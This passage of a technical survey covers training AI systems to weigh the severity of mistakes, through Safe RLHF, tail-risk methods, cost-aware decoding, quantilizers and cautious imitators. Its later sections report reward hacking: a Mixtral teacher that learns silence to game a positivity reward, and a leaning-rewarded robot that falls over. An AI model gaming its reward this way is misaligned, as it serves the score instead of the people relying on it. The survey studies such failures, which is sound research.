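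DPO also ignores how much better one answer is than the other. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) tested the effect on image generators by generating four images per prompt and scoring them with a reward model. Training on the pair whose scores differed most worked better and faster than training on all six pairs, and training on the pair whose scores differed least worked worst.

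A *target margin* is one way to include severity. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives the general form of the loss as −ln σ(r₁ − r₂ − γ), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. A designer could choose a larger margin γ when the rejected answer is more dangerous.

In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) tried this on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. In their data, the errors in each rejected answer were rated as minor, moderate or major. Before training with the margin, they also had other AI models check the preference pairs, either with or without two worked examples. The table shows two measures of how often the model described things that weren't in the image; lower is better.

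| Training | Object HalBench | AMBER |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 53.00 | 35.90 |
| Ordinary DPO | 37.67 | 25.20 |
| Severity weight on rejected answers | 38.00 | 25.10 |
| Severity margin, checkers without examples | 36.00 | 25.50 |
| Severity margin, checkers with two examples | 40.33 | 26.90 |

DPO helped considerably, but adding severity made little consistent difference, probably because the margins were too small. With β = 0.1 and the margin's multiplier at 0.5, γ was 0.05 for a major error and 0.017 for a minor one. A major error could therefore affect a training update at most 3.4% more than a minor one. The experiment also changed the training pairs along with the loss, had no repeated runs, and did not measure how severe the remaining errors were.

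Some methods adjust the loss in the opposite direction. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) gives less weight to pairs with a large reward gap, on the grounds that they are easy and can make the model overconfident. If the reward model scores an overdose far below the right dose, this method gives that pair less weight.

### A separate cost model and a limit on harm

In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues had people rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and label each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. People agreed with each other more often on the separate judgments (69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety) than on a single overall preference (61.7%).

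The helpfulness rankings train a reward model and the safety judgments train a cost model, which learns to give harmful answers scores above zero and harmless ones scores below zero. The original goal was to maximize the reward while keeping the cost of every answer at or below zero. Because this is hard to guarantee for every possible answer, Dai and colleagues limit the average cost instead. Training maximizes

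average reward − λ × (average cost + d)

where d sets how strict the limit is. The algorithm raises λ when the average cost exceeds the limit and lowers it when the model is within the limit. In their tests, this balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any of seven fixed penalties.

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a model trained to imitate demonstrations of good answers. On prompts that included many designed to provoke harmful answers, people judged 53.08% of its answers harmful. After three rounds of Safe RLHF, this fell to 2.45%. The later rounds also added new prompts based on successful attacks, so the improvement can't be attributed to feedback alone. The result shows that feedback on the model's own answers can help remove many harmful ones, but these percentages don't measure whether the worst answers became rarer at the same rate.

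The cost model's scores can also reflect how certain it is that an answer is harmful rather than how severe the harm is. If people label an answer harmful 99% of the time, its cost based on those labels alone is ln 99, or about 4.6, whether the answer is rude or deadly. The rankings add information about which of two answers is worse, but not how much worse.

Another weakness of limiting the average cost is that good answers can offset bad ones, as *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) points out. If 99 answers each have a cost of −2 and one has a cost of 150, the average is −0.48, which would satisfy a limit of zero.

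### Training on the worst outcomes

Chaudhary and colleagues' RA-RLHF method starts with ordinary reinforcement learning, then gradually drops the best-scoring outputs from each batch until it trains only on the worst fraction. Keeping the best-scoring outputs early in training lets the model learn what good outputs look like.

One test of RA-RLHF trained GPT-2 to continue movie reviews positively. On the most negative prompts, the average sentiment score was −1.16 with ordinary reinforcement learning and −0.44 with RA-RLHF. The standard deviations over three training runs were 0.37 and 0.51, so the difference is uncertain. RA-RLHF's advantage was clearer on two toxicity tasks. But these scores cover the hardest prompts, and a model can improve on those without making its rare bad answers to ordinary prompts less frequent.

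Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, look at the worst answers to each prompt instead. They also train a single model whose caution a user can adjust without retraining. They compare it with versions of RA-RLHF trained at fixed levels of caution, and their main tests use a very small model with 70 million parameters. The table gives average safety scores (higher is better).

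| Training focused on | Worst 20% of answers | Worst 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Worst 50% | 5.75 | 9.10 |
| Worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

Training on the worst 10% greatly improved the tail without visibly reducing safety elsewhere. The sentiment task showed a possible trade-off. Compared with training on the worst 90%, training on the worst 10% raised the score for the worst 20% of answers from 0.29 to 0.66 but lowered the score for the worst 80% from 0.89 to 0.79, with standard deviations of about 0.25. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mainly on learned scoring models, which are imperfect substitutes for human judgment.

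*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. The method sorts the costs of the trained model and the original imitator, compares them at each percentile, and requires the total improvement to exceed a target. A designer can give the highest percentiles more weight, or count only those, as CVaR does.

| Model | Answers judged safe |
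|---|---|
| Imitator (supervised fine-tuning only) | 55% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% |
| Percentile constraint, CVaR version | 97% |

The CVaR version had a lower cost in the tail than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, and the reward model rated its answers less helpful. Training and the safety evaluation used the same cost model. GPT-4o-mini also compared the two methods' answers to a separate set of harmful requests. The CVaR version won 28.6% of these comparisons and lost 24.9%, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

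The constraint adds up improvements but doesn't subtract for percentiles that get worse, so with equal weights a model could meet the target by making mildly harmful answers less harmful while its worst answers became more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues say that such reversals typically disappear as training proceeds, but their guarantee depends on the reversals disappearing.

Like RAIL, all these methods measure the tail with a learned score, so they miss harm that the score doesn't capture. They also can't penalize a mistake until the model makes it during training, and a mistake that occurs once in 10,000 answers appears in only about 5% of batches of 512. Focusing on the worst answers makes better use of the severe errors that appear, but doesn't make them appear more often.

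### Choosing the answer with the lowest expected cost

A designer can leave the model unchanged and account for costs when choosing its answer. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies Safe RLHF's trade-off between reward and cost while a frozen model generates text. Minimum Bayes risk decoding instead uses the model's own uncertainty about the right answer.

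Let x be the input, z the correct answer, and c(y, z) the cost of writing y when z is correct. A rule that writes y(x) for each input has an expected cost of

Σ over x of P(x) × [ Σ over z of P(z|x) c(y(x), z) ]

The answer to one input affects only that input's bracket, so the best rule minimizes each bracket separately:

choose the y with the lowest Σ over z of P(z|x) c(y, z)

This is the minimum-expected-cost rule from classification, applied to whole texts. If every wrong answer has a cost of 1 and the right one has a cost of 0, the sum is 1 − P(y|x), so the rule selects the most probable answer. Since the sum can't be computed over every possible text, a program can draw samples from the model as values of z and choose the candidate with the lowest average cost against them.

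Suppose a model copies handwritten prescriptions into a pharmacy's computer, and one is smudged. The model gives "100 mg" a probability of 60% and "10 mg" 40%. Entering a dose ten times too large costs 1,000, entering one ten times too small costs 50, and asking the doctor costs 5.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Enter "100 mg", the most probable reading | 0.4 × 1,000 = 400 |
| Enter "10 mg" | 0.6 × 50 = 30 |
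| Sample a reading from the model | 0.6 × 400 + 0.4 × 30 = 252 |
| Ask the doctor | 5 |

The program should ask. If it can't, it should enter "10 mg", even though that is the less likely reading. The costs also determine how likely a reading must be before the program enters it without asking. It can enter "10 mg" if the chance that the doctor meant "100 mg" is below 10%, but it can enter "100 mg" only if the chance that the doctor meant "10 mg" is below 0.5%.

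The rule depends on calibrated probabilities. If the model wrongly gives "10 mg" a probability of 0.1%, the rule calculates an expected cost of 1 for "100 mg" and selects it, although the true expected cost is 400. Preference training can worsen the problem because it multiplies the imitator's probabilities by a function of the reward. The resulting probabilities reflect both what the model has learned about the prescription and what graders liked, so applying costs to them could count some costs twice.

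Sampling adds its own error. Suppose the chance that the doctor meant "10 mg" is 1%. Entering "100 mg" then has an expected cost of 10, so the program should ask. But about 82% of the time, 20 samples contain no "10 mg", and the program enters "100 mg" without asking.

The cost function must measure harm, not just differences in wording. If the cost were the number of differing characters, "10 mg" and "100 mg" would be one character apart, and a question to the doctor would differ from both by many more, so the program would enter "100 mg", the most probable reading.

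The candidate outputs must also include a safe option, such as asking about a smudged prescription. If the people whose records trained the model never asked, sampling from the model may never produce the question, so the designer has to add it. Asking can also do harm if a patient needs the drug immediately, and its cost then has to include the delay.

| Method | Information needed | Where cost enters | How it can fail |
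|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | The demonstrator's corrections | Nowhere | Treats a fatal mistake like a trivial one |
| AggreVaTe | The demonstrator's cost-to-go after other actions | Target of the classifier | Assumes the demonstrator's skill; trials may do harm |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Recorded outcomes | Weight on each recorded action | No direct penalty for actions missing from the data |
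| Reinforcement learning from preferences | Comparisons of answers | Learned reward | Confuses agreement with severity |
| Safe RLHF | Separate helpfulness and safety judgments | Limit on average learned cost | Good answers offset terrible ones |
| Tail-risk training | A score for each output | Extra emphasis on the worst scores | Misses harm that the score ignores or training never produces |
| Minimum Bayes risk decoding | Calibrated probabilities, costs and a safe candidate | Choice of output | Confident errors, wrong costs or no safe candidate |

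## Where the costs come from, and the case for leaving them out

Every remedy that takes harm into account needs estimates of how harmful each mistake is. Designers often choose imitation because they can't write these costs down, so a remedy may only be as good as the estimates they can find elsewhere.

### Four sources of costs

Experts can rate disasters that haven't happened yet, but rating scales compress large differences. On the air traffic controllers' scale from 0 to 10, a wrong altitude was only about 3.5 times as serious as a wrong speed. If one mistake is 1,000 times as bad as another, a 10-point scale can hardly show the difference.

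Logs of past failures record real harm but may contain no disasters. If one delivery in 10,000 ends in disaster, a log of 1,000 deliveries has about a 90% chance of containing none. An engineer can cause failures on purpose in a simulator, as SCRIM does, but only the kinds the simulator can represent.

A learned critic can score situations missing from the log by generalizing from the ones in it, but its scores can be no more informative than its training labels. SCRIM's critic learned only whether the robot succeeded, and the cost model in Safe RLHF partly learned how sure people were that an answer was harmful.

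The demonstrator's own choices are a fourth source. A doctor who always double-checks a dose presumably thinks a wrong dose is serious, and inverse reinforcement learning infers costs from such choices.

### What careful behavior reveals

Suppose a double-check costs 5 units of the doctor's time, and 1% of doses would be wrong without it. A doctor who minimizes expected cost makes the check whenever

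0.01 × (cost of a wrong dose) ≥ 5

The check shows that the doctor puts the cost at 500 or more. The doctor would behave the same way if the cost were 501 or 5 million, so recording the same choice a thousand times adds no further information about it. An upper limit has to come from a risk the doctor accepts. If the doctor skips the check when only one dose in 10,000 would be wrong, the cost is at most 50,000. When an outcome is disastrous, a careful person takes precautions against even tiny risks, so the records may contain no accepted risk that would set an upper limit.

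Even the lower limit of 500 depends on the doctor's beliefs and attitude to risk. A doctor who thinks that 10% of doses would be wrong will make the check for any cost above 50. So will a risk-averse doctor who minimizes the average cost of the worst 10% of outcomes (a measure called CVaR), because this gives a 1% chance ten times its usual weight.

Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, infer a person's attitude to risk as well as the costs. They make the cost weights add up to 1, because multiplying every cost by the same positive number wouldn't change the person's choices. They assume a person considers a set of probability distributions and minimizes the expected cost under the worst one. A risk-neutral person considers only the true distribution, while an extremely cautious person considers every distribution.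 The algorithm starts with every distribution and removes those that don't fit the person's choices.

Ten people tested the method in a driving game. Each followed a car that could change speed or direction every two seconds. The car slowed down 2.5% of the time. Players had to stay close behind it but received a heavy penalty for passing it. Some dropped back before each possible change, while others stayed close throughout.

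After one minute of training data per player, the method predicted following distance better than a risk-neutral model for 8 of the 10 players, by up to about 30%. For one player, though, the error doubled from 5.6 to 11.6, because the algorithm had ruled out almost no distributions. Averaged over all ten players, the two models had similar errors, 5.85 and 5.96.

The method also underestimated how far the most cautious player would drop back. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that this player had rarely seen the other car slow down and may have overestimated how sharply it would. If so, a mistaken belief affected behavior much as a higher cost would.

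*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) extended the work using a more realistic simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The risk-sensitive model's advantage was greatest when the cars could collide. But nobody could get hurt in either game, so the inferred costs may be a poor measure of how bad a real crash would be.

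### An inconsistent cost matrix

Writing costs down directly is also easy to get wrong. Elkan found an error in the cost matrix published with German Credit, a dataset that Finocchiaro and colleagues used in their experiments.

| | Customer would default | Customer would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the loan | 0 | 1 |
| Approve the loan | 5 | 0 |

The 5 is money the bank loses, and the 1 is profit it misses. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same amount of money whether or not the customer would have repaid, so the two entries in the top row should be equal.

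To show the inconsistency, Elkan imagines a bank with one customer in each cell. The bank earns 1 from the repaid loan and loses 5 on the default, for a net loss of 4. If it instead lends to four customers who all repay, it gains 4. The true difference between the two cases is 8, but the matrix gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of 6.

Measuring every cost from the bank's position before the decision removes the problem. Refusing then costs 0 in both columns, approving a customer who defaults costs 5, and approving one who repays costs −1.

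The error doesn't affect decisions about individual loans. If p is the chance of default, a lender using the published matrix should refuse when 1 − p ≤ 5p, and one using the corrected matrix should refuse when 0 ≤ 5p − (1 − p). Both conditions hold when p is at least 1/6.

The baseline would matter to a system that can influence who applies. Under the published matrix, attracting 100 reliable borrowers and lending to all of them costs 0, the same as attracting nobody, although the bank would gain 100. Robots and AI assistants also influence which situations they face next, so their costs should all be measured from the same baseline.

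### A tenfold error in one cost

If a default costs L and a repaid loan earns 1, the bank should refuse a loan when the chance of default is at least 1 / (1 + L). The table shows what happens when L is 5 but the bank's estimate of it is ten times too high or too low.

| Estimated cost of a default | Threshold for refusing | Worst mistake on one application |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (correct) | 16.7% | None |
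| 50 | 2.0% | Misses an expected profit of 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 66.7% | Accepts an expected loss of 3 |

The low estimate leads to worse individual mistakes, but the high one could cost more overall if most applicants are fairly reliable. Either way, the damage is limited because the bank can only approve or refuse, whereas a system with many possible actions can find the one whose cost is most badly underestimated.

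Hand-written rewards for self-driving cars can contain large errors of this kind. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calculates the mix of successful drives and crashes to which a reward function gives the same score as leaving the car parked. One reward function in the paper scored driving higher than parking whenever there was more than one successful drive for every three crashes. On a 1 km route, with each crash happening halfway along, the break-even point is one crash every 0.83 km.

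### Quantilizers

Plain imitation avoids these errors because nobody has to list the dangers. If a doctor almost never does something, an accurate copy will almost never do it either, even if the designer doesn't realize it is dangerous.

A *quantilizer* is meant to outperform the demonstrator while keeping some of this protection. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the idea, which Jessica Taylor developed in a paper for a 2016 workshop. The designer supplies a score, and the quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the demonstrator's behavior.

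Let p(a) be the demonstrator's probability of action a. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q, so dividing by q makes their probabilities add up to 1:

Q(a) = p(a) / q for actions in the top fraction, and 0 for the rest

An action that straddles the cutoff gets only part of its share. So Q(a) is never more than p(a) / q. Multiplying by any cost c(a) that is never negative, and summing over actions, gives

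Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a) c(a)

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the demonstrator's, and the designer doesn't need to know c.

Suppose one in a million of a trader's plans would crash the market, doing 1,000,000 units of harm, and the rest are harmless. Plans are scored by profit, and the plan that would crash the market is the most profitable.

| How the system chooses a plan | Chance of a crash | Expected harm |
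|---|---|---|
| Copies the trader | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Top 10% by profit | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Top 1% by profit | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Highest profit | Certain | 1,000,000 |

Taylor proves that no other method with the same guarantee gets a higher expected score. If a method gave some action a probability above p(a) / q, a cost that fell only on that action would break the guarantee. The best method therefore gives the top-scoring actions as much probability as this limit allows.

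The KL penalty used in training language models sets no such limit. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains that an output's probability can grow exponentially with its reward. If the plan that causes the crash has a reward 14 points above every other plan, and β is 1, that plan's probability rises from one in a million to about 55%.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also limits how much more likely a new policy can make an action than a safe policy does. This limit makes it possible to estimate the new policy's expected loss from the safe policy's records. Those records must include losses, so someone still has to determine how bad each mistake is.

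### Where quantilizers fall short

The bound is a multiple of the harm the original behavior does. If a quantilizer picks from the top 10% of imitator B's outputs, and B writes the overdose 1% of the time, the quantilizer could write it 10% of the time.

Repeated decisions can weaken the bound further. Suppose a system makes 20 decisions and picks from the top half each time. If each decision does its harm separately, the expected total at most doubles. But if one particular combination of decisions causes the harm, that combination can become about a million (2²⁰) times as likely.

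A score can also leave out something good that the demonstrator does. Suppose a technician runs a safety test in half of all repairs, and repairs without the test are faster. A quantilizer that picks from the fastest half would never run the test. The harm from skipping it would double, which is the most the bound allows, but that harm may already have been large.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when each approach has the best guarantee. Quantilizing has the best guarantee if the score may greatly overestimate an action's true value but can't underestimate it by more than a fixed amount. If the score can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

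Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores, building them by behavior cloning on the top-scoring demonstrations. On all three tasks, the quantilizers beat agents trained to maximize the score. One of those agents, trained to make a robot lean forward, made it fall over instead of walk.

Copying the top 1% of demonstrations worked much better than plain imitation on the walking task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee.

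### An imitator that asks for help

The bound assumes that the designer can sample from the demonstrator's real behavior, which a learned imitator only approximates. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, propose an imitator designed to underestimate the demonstrator's probabilities. It gives each action the lowest probability that any leading model of the demonstrator assigns to it, and the leftover probability is its chance of asking for help.

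| Choice | Model 1 | Model 2 | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| 20 mg | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| 100 mg | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Ask the doctor | – | – | 10% |

If model 1 is correct, the patient never gets 100 mg, even though the imitator takes model 2 into account. The patient gets 20 mg 11% of the time, slightly more often than under the doctor, because the imitator gives it 10% of the time and the doctor gives it another 1% when asked. In general, if the imitator asks the demonstrator with probability θ, no action becomes more than 1 + θ times as likely as under the demonstrator.

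This protection works only if the true model is among the leading models. A model is in this group if its current probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all more probable models. If the true model starts with probability w, it stays in the group forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, that probability is at least 99.9%.

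Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that requests for help become rare, and that events extremely unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely. These results cover environments that never restart and harms with no maximum. But the bounds are far too loose to be useful. With two possible actions and the same w and α, the sum of θ³ over all time could be as high as 4.8 × 10³⁴, which would allow the imitator to ask at every step for longer than any machine will run.

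In a small simulation, the imitator needed far less help. It learned to choose restaurants for three demanding clients by copying a travel agent, starting with about half a million possible models. Over 20 runs, it requested help about 487 times per run, out of roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client quit. The starting models included the true one, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that assuming this is often unrealistic. They also have no general way to choose α.

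### When an optimizer stays close to an imitator

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a KL penalty to keep the trained model close to an ordinary imitator. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) warn in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty may not keep the model close to the demonstrator.

Suppose the doctor never writes the overdose and imitator B writes it 1% of the time. The forward KL from the doctor to B is only 0.01 nats. A model that always writes the overdose has a KL of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from B, but an infinite KL from the doctor. A small error in the imitator therefore lets an optimizer do something the doctor would never do while incurring only a small KL penalty.

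Cohen and colleagues argue that new situations will keep providing such opportunities. For any model of the demonstrator, there is another that behaves identically until some simple event happens for the first time, then does whatever earns the most reward. Data from before the event cannot distinguish the two, so an ideal Bayesian imitator that favors short descriptions must give the second model some probability. If the second model's description is 20 bits longer, it gets about a millionth of the first model's probability, and an optimizer can adopt its behavior with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most 20 × ln 2, or 13.9 nats. More training data raises this limit extremely slowly, because there is nearly always some simple event that hasn't happened yet.

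They tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral. One copy played a teacher and was rewarded for how positive a student's replies sounded, while the original model played the student. The teacher could diverge from the original model by at most 20 nats over a whole conversation. It learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing too, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward.

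With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher was silent only part of the time. Even 10 nats is enough to make something the imitator does in one of every 22,000 conversations happen every time, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers stay silent in even one in 22,000. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's conversations better in about 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat version and 89% with the 20-nat version.

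The behavior was poor but not catastrophic, and the theorem describes an idealized imitator that nobody can build. The experiment also didn't test the claim that policies with nearly the highest possible reward tend to be simple.

Cohen and colleagues suggest penalizing divergence from the cautious imitator instead. If the true model is among the leading ones, the cautious imitator's probabilities are never higher than the demonstrator's, so the penalty is at least as strong as one based on the demonstrator, and infinite for anything the demonstrator would never do. But the system would sometimes have to ask for help instead of acting, and nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for large language models.

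### Using costs as weights

These risks are much greater with an optimizer than with imitation alone. If an imitator makes a mistake costing 1,000 once in 22,000 decisions, its expected cost is about 0.045 per decision. An optimizer allowed to move 10 nats away from the imitator could make the same mistake every time. But imitator B's overdoses have an expected cost of 10 even without an optimizer, and leaving costs out of training does not reduce that.

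Weighting the demonstrations by cost is a middle course. Suppose every demonstrated action gets a weight w(a) between 1 and M. The ideal imitator is then

q(a) = p(a) w(a) / Σ p(a) w(a)

The denominator is at least 1 and w(a) is at most M, so q(a) is at most M × p(a). This is the quantilizer's bound with M in place of 1/q. The ideal imitator's expected cost is therefore at most M times the demonstrator's, however wrong the weights are.

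A system that directly minimizes an estimated cost can choose actions that no human demonstrated. Suppose a designer forgets a dangerous drug interaction, so the cost function favors a drug that no doctor would prescribe. A system that minimizes this cost would prescribe the drug every time. An ideal imitator trained on weighted demonstrations would never prescribe it, because the drug appears in none of the demonstrations.

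The limit doesn't cover the errors of an imperfect imitator. Bad weights can make those errors worse, as they did for the robots whose training favored states near the object. Failures that frequent are at least easy to notice in testing.

Rough costs are often good enough for a known danger. In the smudged prescription example, changing the cost of an overdose from 1,000 to 100 or 10,000 doesn't change what the program should do, which is ask the doctor. A danger that nobody has thought of has no cost to adjust, and the demonstrator's habits may be the only protection against it.
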